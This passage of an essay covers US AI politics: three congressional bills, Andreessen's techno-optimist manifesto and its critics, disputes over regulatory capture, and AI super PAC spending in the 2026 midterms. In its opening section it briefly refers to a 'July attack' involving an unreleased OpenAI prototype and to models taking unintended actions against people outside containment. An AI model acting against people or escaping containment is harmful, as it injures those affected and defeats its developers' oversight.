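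The three proposals before Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, with power to block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe how they differ:

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan | Adam Schiff | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who examines models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
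| Main control | The regulator can block a model, but there are no binding federal safety standards | A developer needs approval before each release | Models must meet government standards before internal or external use |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to the strong precautionary principle, since a developer would need permission before releasing a model. As with medicines, how much this slowed AI would depend on how long approval took and what evidence the regulator accepted. A release licence alone would not have stopped the July attack, though, because OpenAI had not released the prototype. The SAFE AI Act would cover systems a company uses only internally. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, which would give them a financial reason to keep test systems contained.

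The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what accelerationists fear. It would let the regulator limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, or the resources that go into developing them, and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Such a power would let the government act if AI began to improve itself faster than people could follow. If misused, it could also hold back useful work or favour one company over another. A limit on capabilities would also require a better way to measure them than anyone has yet.

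The draft has one Republican backer, Maloy. Its emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most of its other provisions would take effect after 18 months. If the compute needed for a given ability fell to a fifth of its previous level each year, a threshold Congress chose today would be about eleven times too high by then.

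## How the manifestos describe critics, and how critics reply

Andreessen argues against rules for AI and gives mostly unflattering explanations of why people want them. In October 2023 Fortune described both of his essays as largely concerned with "bashing Andreessen’s ideological opponents". Some of his claims about these opponents can be tested, such as the claim that large companies use fear to get rules that keep small ones out, but much of the rest only gives readers a reason not to listen to them.

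### Bad ideas, not bad people

Andreessen says in the manifesto that his enemies are "not bad people – but rather bad ideas". He calls them "zombie ideas", meaning failed ideas that persist, many of them derived from Communism. Calling an idea a zombie lets a writer avoid examining its current form. The description is also wrong as a history of the fear of AI, which Alan Turing and the mathematician Norbert Wiener expressed without drawing on Communism. Turing said in 1951 that machines might eventually take control, and Wiener warned in 1960 about machines that pursue a purpose their makers did not really want.

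Marc Andreessen says his enemies are bad ideas rather than bad people, but he keeps to that distinction mainly in his wording. One enemy is the "know-it-all credentialed expert worldview", which he calls "delusional, unelected, and unaccountable". "Unelected" describes people, so the complaint must be about the experts. Another is the "nihilistic wish, so trendy among our elites" for less energy and more death, but most people who want AI slowed want this because they expect deaths otherwise. The insult "decel" similarly lumps together people who want three months of tests and people who want no more technology.

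Andreessen describes people who hold the bad ideas as unwell. He says they suffer from *ressentiment*, Nietzsche's term for a grievance that turns into a moral code, and offers to help them out of their "self-imposed labyrinth of pain". This leaves a critic with no good reply, because an angry one confirms the diagnosis. In the 1940s, C. S. Lewis described the error of explaining how someone came to be wrong without first showing that he is wrong. Andreessen does argue elsewhere that his critics are wrong, but where those arguments fail, the diagnosis doesn't support his case.

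### One campaign, twelve names

Andreessen also says that a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology and life has run for six decades. He lists twelve names for it, including "existential risk", "tech ethics", "trust and safety", "risk management", "Sustainable Development Goals" and "de-growth".

People who work under these names often disagree. Trust and safety teams remove fraud, threats and images of child abuse from online platforms, which has little to do with whether a future AI system could escape control. AI ethicists and safety researchers are often rivals. The United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals include growth of at least 7% a year in the poorest countries, while supporters of degrowth want rich economies to shrink. Andreessen acknowledges some of these divisions in his June essay on a16z's website. He describes how people who feared extinction grew frustrated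 when the debate shifted to hate speech, and he accepts that every platform needs some restrictions. His manifesto, published four months later, does not make these distinctions.

Andreessen puts the twelve names under one heading, which makes an argument against one of them seem to count against them all. A reader who agrees that opponents of nuclear power did harm may come to distrust a researcher who tests whether a model can help someone make a virus. The word "campaign" also implies coordination, but Andreessen gives no evidence of any.

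### The cult charge

In the June essay, Andreessen writes that AI risk "has developed into a cult". To support this, he quotes Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, the belief that a fundamental transformation of society is coming, and adds AI references in brackets. He identifies the transformation as the arrival of AI and the purified world that follows as one with AI bans.

Warnings about AI risk do resemble religious prophecy, but so does Andreessen's manifesto. He says he brings "the good news", names patron saints, calls AI "our Philosopher’s Stone" and predicts an "intelligence takeoff". The Economist's *The Singularity is Nigh!* counted 113 uses of "we believe" and noted that e/acc describes itself as a "meta-religion". A forecast can sound like prophecy and still be right, so neither side can refute the other by comparing it to a religion.

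Andreessen also warns that cults can turn violent, and this warning has some basis. Prosecutors have charged several people linked to the Zizians, a small group that split from the rationalists, with murder. The rationalists are a community in the San Francisco area and online that tries to improve how people reason and worries a lot about AI. But the crimes of a splinter group are poor evidence about Hinton, or about the many AI researchers in Grace and colleagues' survey who took extinction risk seriously.

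Andreessen's claim that critics are "already calling for physical violence" refers mainly to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the rationalist community and has warned about AI for two decades. In March 2023, Yudkowsky proposed in Time magazine that governments ban large training runs by treaty and be willing to destroy a secret data centre by airstrike. The proposal is extreme and could start a war, but it asks governments to enforce a treaty and doesn't invite private attacks. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, considers the reasoning no different from governments' calculations about nuclear risks since 1945. The humanities scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of *Why AI Will Save the World*, calls Yudkowsky "scarcely a typical critic of AI" and objects that Andreessen attributes the most extreme view to all critics.

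Andreessen offers vanity as another explanation for why people build AI while warning about it. He quotes John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." The mismatch between what these developers say and do deserves an explanation, but it need not be vanity. In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team can fear a disaster and still race because it would rather win than see a rival win.

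### Baptists and Bootleggers

Andreessen's most serious argument about motives comes from *Bootleggers and Baptists*, a short 1983 paper by the economist Bruce Yandle. When Yandle joined a White House council in 1976 to review proposed regulations, he expected to teach regulators some economics. He found that many of them already knew plenty, and that companies were sometimes afraid he would succeed in removing a costly rule. He explained this using the example of laws that close bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists support these laws for moral reasons, and bootleggers support them because they sell more illegal alcohol when the legal sellers are closed.

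Yandle stated the theory more exactly in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999). A social regulation lasts when both kinds of supporter demand it, and neither can usually succeed alone. Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to act, and bootleggers supply money and political help.

The theory also predicts what the rules will look like. Bootleggers care about the details of a rule, while Baptists care about its principle, so a bootlegger would support a ban on Sunday sales but not on Sunday drinking. Yandle's signs of bootlegger influence include stricter rules for new plants than for old ones, and requirements to use a particular technology. In 1977 Congress made every new coal-fired power station install expensive scrubbers, even if it burned clean coal. This pleased environmental groups and also producers of dirty eastern coal, because their western competitors lost the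 advantage of selling cleaner coal.

Protection of the northern spotted owl followed the same pattern. The timber company Weyerhaeuser restricted logging on 320,000 acres of its own land, while the rules closed more than five million acres of federal forest to logging. Timber prices soared, and the company's first-quarter profits rose 81%.

Andreessen uses the theory to argue that the bootleggers win and the Baptists end up wondering what went wrong. Yandle's paper doesn't support that. The Sunday laws did close the bars, and the owls kept their forest. Someone may profit from a rule that also does what its sincere supporters wanted.

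Andreessen's main example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed after the financial crisis. He says the big banks took it over and are now "much, much larger". They are larger in dollars, but three of the four largest American banks grew more slowly than the economy between 2010 and 2022, and size alone doesn't show whether a bank has become safer.

### What a motive can prove

Yandle's theory helps explain why a rule passes, but it doesn't address whether the danger behind the rule is real. A small calculation shows how much a motive should change anyone's mind about the danger.

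Suppose a reader puts the chance of some danger at 5%. An independent expert would warn of it 90% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. After hearing the warning, the reader should raise the estimate to

(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 32%.

If the reader then learns that someone pays the expert to give warnings, and that the expert would have given this one 90% of the time whether or not the danger was real, the estimate should go back to 5% but no lower, because a worthless warning isn't evidence of safety. By the same logic, a statement against the speaker's interest deserves more weight, as when Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers.

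Andreessen concedes that arguments need an answer whatever the motive behind them. But he also writes that anyone who receives a salary or grant to "foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger, which assumes that the money pays for panic and not for research. His evidence about universities is a link to a Stanford report. Jacobs followed the link and found that researchers already working at Stanford had studied AI's benefits as well as its dangers.

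### Following the money on every side

If financial interest is a reason for suspicion, it applies to everyone in the dispute:

| Who | What they want | What they could gain | What a purely selfish account leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donors to safety groups | Limits on the most capable models | Some invested early in Anthropic, which rules might favour over its rivals | Some were donors years before Anthropic existed |
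| Anthropic | Disclosure rules, and no advanced chips for China | Customers' trust and weaker competitors | It supported an exemption for small companies |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Few rules on development | A higher value for its AI investments | Its stake in OpenAI could gain from rules that kept newcomers out |

Andreessen has a stronger case against the donors than against salaried researchers. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, have paid for much of the work on AI safety, and both invested early in Anthropic. Sam Bankman-Fried, the only donor Andreessen names, put about $500 million from his cryptocurrency business into Anthropic before his conviction for fraud. These investments are conflicts of interest, but Tallinn had been funding safety research for about a decade when Anthropic began in 2021, so his investment can't explain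 why he started.

The companies' record on regulation is mixed. Three weeks before the June essay, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the Senate for an agency to license powerful models. Yandle would expect an established company to want such a rule, although Altman also asked senators to spare small companies. Two years later, he told the Senate that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous.

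Two California bills are a rough test of Yandle's view that moral appeals need commercial support. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, and Newsom vetoed it. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and it became law. Both outcomes fit his view, though two bills are weak evidence. But SB 53 is stricter on large established companies than on new ones, so it lacks the details he tells readers to look for.

Opponents of regulation can be bootleggers too. Yandle wrote in 1983 that regulation is "relief for some and a burden for others", and the same is true of removing it. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a paper by an economist who served in several administrations, applies the theory to deregulation and finds that which moral arguments succeed depends on who is in power. Andreessen's moral arguments are that AI could save lives and that China is a danger. Many people sincerely believe both, and an investor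 in AI profits if legislators believe them too.

Yandle also noted that industries with national markets have reason to prefer one federal law. This implies that AI companies and their investors will favour preemption whatever they think of safety, though a national rule could still be good policy.

### Sacks and Anthropic

David Sacks, the White House adviser who supported chip sales to China, brought the bootlegger charge into government. On 14 October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture is when a regulator or its rules come to serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

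Sacks was answering Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who had just published a talk he gave in Berkeley, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025). In it, Clark compared humanity to a child afraid of shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and sees only clothes on a chair, but people who look closely at AI, he said, find "a real and mysterious creature". He added that his argument doesn't depend on whether AI is conscious, because nobody can fully explain or predict its behaviour either way.

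Sacks has a point about the tone. Clark wanted his listeners to be afraid, and he observed that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things". He also questioned other people's motives, saying some were spending "tremendous amounts of money" to convince the public that AI is just a tool. But the policies he proposed don't look much like regulatory capture, because they would apply first to companies like his own. He urged people to make AI companies share data on jobs, monitor harm to users' mental health, and publish what they know about misaligned systems.

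The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Clark called the attack "perplexing", and notes that Sacks is a venture capitalist. A week later, according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, published a longer answer. He wrote that Anthropic had proposed an early version of SB 53's exemption for smaller companies, and that harming start-ups "makes no sense for us" because they are among its most important customers.

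The exemption is the better of these two answers, since a company trying to keep out newcomers would be unlikely to ask regulators to exempt them. The point about customers applies only to start-ups that buy Anthropic's models, and a company can want more customers while also wanting fewer competitors.

Amodei argued that selling chips to China is a greater threat to American leadership than any state law. That position suits Anthropic's business, although the company also gave up revenue by refusing to serve Chinese-controlled companies. In much of his statement, Amodei responded to the charge that Anthropic was hostile to the Trump administration. He mentioned a $200 million defence agreement and said he agreed with Vice President JD Vance. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman also defended the company, as Nolan reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*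 (2025).

### Thiel and the Antichrist

Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, has given the harshest description of AI's critics. He gave four private lectures in San Francisco in September and October 2025, and The Washington Post obtained recordings. AFP's *Tech billionaire Thiel says Greta Thunberg servant of 'Antichrist'* (2025) reports that he called Thunberg, the climate activist, and critics of AI "legionnaires of the Antichrist", and argued that limits on technology could lead to worldwide totalitarian rule.

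Thiel said that people in earlier centuries would have imagined the Antichrist as a mad scientist, but that in this century it is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", someone "like Greta or Eliezer" (Thunberg and Yudkowsky). Gizmodo points out that Thiel once funded Yudkowsky. According to Fortune (2026), the underlying political argument is that calls for far-reaching regulation and strong global institutions could prepare the way for a world government that suppresses dissent and freezes innovation.

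Thiel developed the idea in an essay that Fortune (2026) discussed in July. He draws on a story by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov, in which the Antichrist promises peace and wins the world's affection before he rules it. The Antichrist's legionnaires don't know whom they serve. The story makes it impossible for critics to answer the accusation that they serve him, because a critic who is kind, reasonable and concerned about safety fits the description best.

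The serious argument beneath the theology is that an authority strong enough to stop AI everywhere might be strong enough to abolish political freedom, and frightened people might accept it. Many safety researchers agree that this would be a disaster, and Brennan notes that existential risk includes permanent dictatorship as well as extinction. Buterin worries about it too, which is why his proposed pause needs signatures from several international bodies. But the danger depends on how much power a measure creates, and a law that makes companies publish their safety plans creates far less than a world government would have.

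*Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, by Joe Lonsdale, defends Thiel's lectures. Lonsdale, who has known Thiel for almost 25 years, argues that old models can help people think about new threats. That is true if the model helps someone tell a dangerous proposal from a harmless one, but Thiel's version applies to a climate activist and an AI researcher alike.

### Reactionary politics, or an old mistake

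The columnist Ezra Klein answered the manifesto in the New York Times ten days after it appeared. In his column, which New Savanna's *Ezra Klein on Andreesen's Reactionary Futurism* (2023) quotes at length, Klein finds Andreessen's politics more distinctive than his views on technology. He calls them "reactionary futurism" because they combine a reactionary's disgust with modern society and a futurist's hopes for tomorrow. In his reading, the enemy is anyone who wants to tie technology to social goals.

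Klein concedes that regulators have been too hard on nuclear power, and that the left has an uneasy relationship with individual achievement. He then asks why Andreessen ignores the great advances in solar power, wind and batteries. He suggests it is because public policy did much to produce them, so the credit would go to people Andreessen doesn't want to celebrate. Klein calls trust "the most essential technology of all," and his most practical objection is that contempt will turn voters against technology and slow it down.

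Later polls are compatible with this. Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37% in 2021. But they had many other reasons for concern, and few are likely to have read the manifesto.

In *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet* (Crooked Timber, 2023), political scientist Henry Farrell compares Andreessen's manifesto to a nineteenth-century creed that also promised mastery over nature. The earlier creed glorified the state rather than markets, but both treat opponents of a small elite as "champions of ignorance and enemies of progress". Farrell finds it ironic that Hayek, whom Andreessen names as one of his saints, had attacked the earlier creed.

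In *Why can't our tech billionaires learn anything new?*, Dave Karpf (2023) disputes the manifesto's account of who holds power. Andreessen writes as though pessimists had been in charge for decades, but Karpf, who studies old issues of Wired magazine, replies that technological optimists have been in charge since the 1990s. In his account, governments cut taxes on the rich and stopped regulating technology monopolies, and magazines put founders on their covers. The optimists promised that markets and engineers would solve environmental problems and make everyone richer. Karpf thinks they should answer for the results, and he describes Andreessen's optimism as a shield, a way of asking the public to judge investors by their ambitions.

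Karpf has a good example in Andreessen's own firm, which promoted cryptocurrency ventures such as the online game Axie Infinity. The game's token later lost more than 90% of its value. The rest of the record is more mixed than Karpf suggests. He cites inequality and climate change, but technology and trade also helped reduce the share of the world's people in extreme poverty from more than a third in 1990 to about a tenth in 2019.

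Karpf also objects that "technology isn't a dial" that people can only turn up or down. He argues that the future of AI depends on whether the largest profits come from weapons or laboratory science, and on whether governments demand audits before they use a system. A government could pay for chip factories to speed AI up and still protect patients' privacy. Buterin reached a similar conclusion a month later, though he was much more worried about superintelligence.

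Karpf recommends pragmatism rather than optimism or pessimism, by which he means asking how a technology works, whom it will affect and who can change its course. He points out that trust and safety staff already do this, and that many of them work for Silicon Valley companies. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?*, calls himself a techno-optimist, but says this means working for a good future rather than declaring one inevitable.

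### One family?

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who once co-led Google's team on ethical AI, and the philosopher Émile Torres reject the division into optimists and doomers. They see both as branches of one family, which they call TESCREAL after seven overlapping movements and ideas:

- **Transhumanism:** people should use technology to enhance themselves.
- **Extropianism:** humanity should expand into space and create new kinds of minds.
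- **Singularitarianism:** superhuman intelligence will arrive fairly soon.
- **Cosmism:** much the same as extropianism.
- **Rationalism:** the community that Yudkowsky founded.
- **Effective altruism:** the movement that e/acc's name plays on.
- **Longtermism:** the long-term future matters enormously.

*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a paper presented by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, argues that the TESCREAL ideologies drive the attempt to build artificial general intelligence, and traces them to the Anglo-American eugenics movement. In Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, Torres sketches a map of ideologies five feet square. Accelerationists and effective altruists are about an inch apart on it, while AI ethics, which is concerned with exploited workers and biased programs, is three feet away.

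Brennan, a critic of the theory, accepts part of it. Yudkowsky and Andreessen disagree about whether to build AI, but both expect it to transform everything soon and hope that humanity's descendants will spread among the stars. An outsider may miss these assumptions because neither side argues about them. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is coming may reasonably think the quarrel has little to do with the harms AI does now.

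But people don't hold the seven ideas as a package. Brennan observes that many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. The main disagreement is also factual. If AI could drive humanity extinct within 30 years, people have good reason to worry about it even if they don't care about trillions of future beings. Neither the ideas' eugenic ancestry nor the involvement of bootleggers can settle whether AI is that dangerous.

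How close these people seem to each other depends on what is compared. Torres and Yudkowsky both support a moratorium on advanced AI, so on policy they are close to each other and far from Andreessen. Thiel groups Yudkowsky with Thunberg. Three writers have classified Yudkowsky differently, but none of their classifications shows whether he is right about AI.

### The critics' own labels

Critics of the techno-optimists also use labels freely. The Economist's essay calls the manifesto a creed for "the cult of progress". Third Bit's *Technofascism* (2026) traces Silicon Valley's politics through Thiel's support for Curtis Yarvin, a blogger who wants an unelected chief executive to govern the United States. In a New York Times column reproduced in Open Source Ecology's *Marc Andreessen*, Elizabeth Spiers writes that Andreessen's kind of authoritarian is "a C.E.O. who operates as king". Karpf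 calls Marinetti and Land "anti-democratic fascists" and the manifesto a billionaire's mid-life crisis. One reader of Klein's column attributed such views to unpopularity in childhood, which is as weak an argument as the charge of *ressentiment*.

Some of these labels have a factual basis. Marinetti co-wrote the Fascist Manifesto in 1919, ten years after the text that Andreessen paraphrases, and Yarvin argues against democracy. These facts matter when someone with such associations seeks political power.

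Quoting Marinetti doesn't make Andreessen a fascist. He lists authoritarianism among his enemies and writes that strong liberal democracies "safeguard liberty and peace". His saints also include Bertrand Russell, a socialist who went to prison for his pacifism, and the economist Brad DeLong, who worked in Bill Clinton's Treasury. By the reasoning that makes him a fascist for quoting Marinetti, naming Russell would make him a socialist. Even if the label were accurate, it wouldn't settle whether a compute threshold is a sensible way to regulate models.

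In *Regarding "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto"*, Daniel Drezner suggests a fairer way to assess such texts, which is to identify what is new in them and then check whether it is true. He warns against shouting that everything is wrong, because much of what such writers say is accurate and already well known. The manifesto's points about the benefits of growth and vaccines fit that description. Its claim of a six-decade campaign is newer and much harder to support.

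James Pethokoukis, a policy writer at the American Enterprise Institute who defends the manifesto, makes the most careful version of that claim. In *The Conservative Futurist*, published the same month, he argues that American culture turned against technology around 1970, and that gloomy films, environmental fears and burdensome rules helped slow growth. His argument doesn't depend on a conspiracy, and he accepts that government should pay for research. The timing fits, since American productivity grew about half as fast in the two decades after 1973 as in the two before. But productivity growth also fell sharply in France, even though France was rapidly building nuclear reactors.

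## From manifesto to elections and the White House

In July 2024, nine months after the manifesto, Andreessen and Horowitz announced that they would support Donald Trump for president. Andreessen had endorsed Hillary Clinton over Trump in 2016. Over the next two years, their programme was well received inside the new administration but unpopular with voters, and by late 2026 the administration was following it less closely.

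### The 2024 endorsement

The two investors explained the decision on their firm's podcast. They said they would back any candidate who supported small technology companies, and they objected to the Biden administration's policies on cryptocurrency, AI and antitrust. For Andreessen the final straw was Biden's proposal to tax unrealised capital gains, which are rises in the value of assets that their owners haven't sold. The tax would have applied only to people worth more than $100 million, but founders and their investors hold much of their wealth in such assets.

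On AI, they read out a promise in Trump's platform to repeal Biden's "dangerous executive order" of October 2023, which required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Horowitz said Trump had told them over dinner that AI was "very scary" but that America had to win, because a Chinese victory would make for a very bad world. Horowitz agreed, and compared making rules for a future sentient model to outlawing cars because someone might build one that went 500 miles an hour. He said that "when things start happening that do need regulation, then we should regulate them".

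In Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026), which quotes the podcast at length, Mike Masnick says he thinks the policy reasons were a pretext. He points out how much time the two men spent complaining that Biden wouldn't meet them and that the head of the securities regulator had ignored at least half a dozen requests, while Trump gave them a three-hour dinner. But people usually seek meetings because they want policies, so the two motives are hard to separate. Their donations suggest that AI was not yet their main concern. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, they gave $7 million to a pro-Trump group in that election and $70 million to cryptocurrency super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates.

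### The programme in office

Trump repealed Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and three days later told officials to write a plan for preserving American "dominance" in AI. In February Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The White House published the plan in July as *Winning the Race*. It contained more than 90 measures, including faster permits for data centres, encouragement for models that anyone can download, and a review to find federal rules that hold AI back. By December, when Trump issued an order against state AI laws, the White House had adopted most of what Andreessen and Horowitz wanted.

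Their firm also supplied some of the officials. Sriram Krishnan, a former partner, became a White House adviser on AI, and Scott Kupor, the firm's managing partner for many years, took charge of federal personnel policy.

The endorsement may not have produced the policy, since Trump had other reasons for it, including the rivalry with China and the support of many other technology companies. *Winning the Race* also made proposals that don't fit the manifesto. It called on the government to test frontier models for national security risks, fund research on controlling AI, and require federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA from companies that screen their orders.

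### Who paid for Leading the Future

The White House could not permanently override state AI laws without Congress. In August 2025, about eight weeks after the Senate voted down a ban on such laws, a super PAC called Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million in pledges. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules instead of state laws. Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* quotes its purpose as "identifying, maintaining, and growing pro-AI candidates". Its donors say they are trying to keep the United States from losing the AI race to China, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026).

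In April 2026 the network said that it and its affiliates had raised over $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), but its super PAC had reported raising only $75.5 million by the end of March. Four people gave $75 million of that. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) lists $25 million each from Andreessen and Horowitz, and $12.5 million each from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. Some of the rest may be in Build American AI, an allied nonprofit that runs advertisements about AI policy. Such groups don't have to name their donors, as NOTUS explains.

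Another part of the gap is a promised donation that never arrived. The Brockmans gave $25 million, but some reports count the promise and say $50 million. Leading the Future had said the couple would give $25 million in 2025 and the same again in 2026. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) relays the New York Times' account that the second payment did not come. In June 2026, Brockman told OpenAI's staff that he had "no plans to donate more at this time" and that he felt terrible that the super PAC had become such a distraction for them.

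OpenAI employees had criticised the first donation as an attempt by their leaders to block regulation. In July, a group of them said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance. In *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, Lovely (2026) attributes the reversal to their pressure. Ron Conway, a Democratic investor who gave $500,000 to one of the network's committees, also came to regret his donation, according to a man who works for him.

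### Advertisements that leave out AI

Leading the Future copied its method from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. A group using this method raises so much money that legislators fear becoming a target, attacks a prominent opponent as a warning to the rest, and spreads smaller sums among friendly candidates of both parties. Many of these candidates were going to win anyway, and their victories make the group look powerful. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites in 2026, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

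Leading the Future runs one committee for Democrats, Think Big, and another for Republicans, American Mission. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes a Think Big advertisement praising a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA", and another advertisement promoting a Texas Republican, Chris Gober, as a "MAGA warrior". American Mission spent about $372,000 showing a similar advertisement for Gober across his district. It never mentioned AI explicitly and referred only to technology investment that would "defeat China" (Texas Tribune, 2026). Researchers had catalogued more than 175 advertisements from AI super PACs by August, and most of them also did not discuss AI (Arizona Capitol Times, 2026).

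The silence isn't scandalous, because super PACs use whatever message moves voters. But a candidate who wins on other subjects has no mandate for light regulation, and a group that believed its cause was popular would probably mention it. In a legal complaint in May, the Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for disclosure, alleged that the network's American Mission and Think Big had hidden their spending by paying suppliers through shell companies (Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026)).

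### The campaign against Alex Bores

A prominent opponent was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act and sought the Democratic nomination for a Manhattan seat in Congress in 2026. Think Big spent $8.16 million against him, by far its largest expense, according to Transformer's *Think Big* (2026).

Bores called this a venture capital investment because the possible returns were so large (NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*). The comparison makes sense, because if a lenient national law were worth $10 billion to the donors, spending $100 million on elections would pay for itself if it raised the chance of getting that law by one percentage point.

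Public First, an opposing network that wants stronger safeguards, spent between $13 million and $15 million supporting Bores, according to differing counts. Sledge (2026) calculates in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two networks together spent $21.3 million on this one candidate, or 42% of what they spent in all the primaries.

Bores lost to Micah Lasher in June, finishing second. It is hard to credit Leading the Future with the result, since more AI money supported Bores than opposed him. It is even harder to call the result a victory for the group, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI thought it significant that Leading the Future did not celebrate, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). The same week in Utah, the Republican legislator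 Doug Fiefia won a state Senate race after months of attacking AI money. The White House had earlier pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill.

There is little sign that the attack on Bores frightened other legislators, if that was its aim. Members of Congress introduced stricter AI bills in the second half of the year than in the first.

### Money on the other side

By November, three groups of donors were spending on AI policy:

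| Network | What it wants | Main donors | Results in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light regulation, with national rules replacing state laws | Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans | Lost in South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina; won safe seats and one in Florida |
| Public First | Binding rules for frontier developers | Anthropic and people who work there | Its Democrats won, and all but one of its main Republicans lost |
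| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | To make AI companies' money a liability for candidates | AI workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Everyone they opposed lost |

The networks disagree less than their attacks on each other suggest. According to a news story that Rep. Lieu's office reposted, Leading the Future and Public First both accept some safeguards and agree on protecting children online. They differ most over whether a federal standard should override state laws.

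Public First also has problems with transparency and self-interest. Anthropic has given at least $40 million to an affiliated nonprofit, which does not disclose its donors. When Anthropic announced the first $20 million in February, it said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while opponents of regulation spent vast sums (WYSU, 2026). Sledge reports that Anthropic has barred the nonprofit from spending Anthropic's money on elections, but Amodei gave $1 million separately. AI companies, executives and investors in both camps put over $180 million into political groups before the midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026).

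How much of this reached voters is less certain. Leading the Future's side must have spent more than $30 million, since Think Big and a newer committee, Building the Future, had reported $21.3 million between them by 1 December, and the network had spent another $9.3 million supporting Republicans by about July. White's tracker, Citation Needed, puts the total at $37.6 million. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) gives $27.9 million up to 6 November, which is too low, because *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) had already counted $28.4 million by mid-October. Gage puts spending by groups favouring regulation at $44.4 million up to 6 November.

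On that figure, the groups favouring regulation outspent Leading the Future by about 18%, compared with 59% on Gage's numbers. All these totals predate the full post-election accounts, which were due on 3 December, and may change again.

### What the money achieved

Leading the Future became cautious after the New York primary. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future reported no new donations between July and September, and $200,000 of its late spending went to Nathaniel Moran, who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

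Its biggest bet was on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Two of its committees spent $4.8 million supporting her, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Her opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline", won the election.

Most of these defeats probably had more to do with party than with AI. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats on 3 November. Gage names 13 candidates whom Leading the Future or Public First supported in notable races. All five Democrats won and seven of the eight Republicans lost, so party alone would have predicted 12 of the 13 results. The exception was Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator from Nebraska whom Public First supported. In one Florida district, a Democrat supported by Leading the Future beat a Republican supported by Public First.

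The perfect record of the Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together warrants the same caution, because nine of the ten candidates they opposed were Republicans. (Gage counts 11 because both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio.) The tenth, Jimmy Gomez, is a Democrat from Los Angeles, so the national swing can't explain his loss.

Votes on data centres give clearer evidence because they had no party labels. Local voters in ten states decided 41 measures on the same day, and the industry lost 40 of them. Almost 20 of the measures were in Ohio, and the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. People often oppose data centres over electricity bills, water or noise, so these votes don't show what they think about safety tests for models. But rapid AI development requires many data centres, and the manifesto's promise of abundant energy and intelligence means little to residents who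 expect only higher bills.

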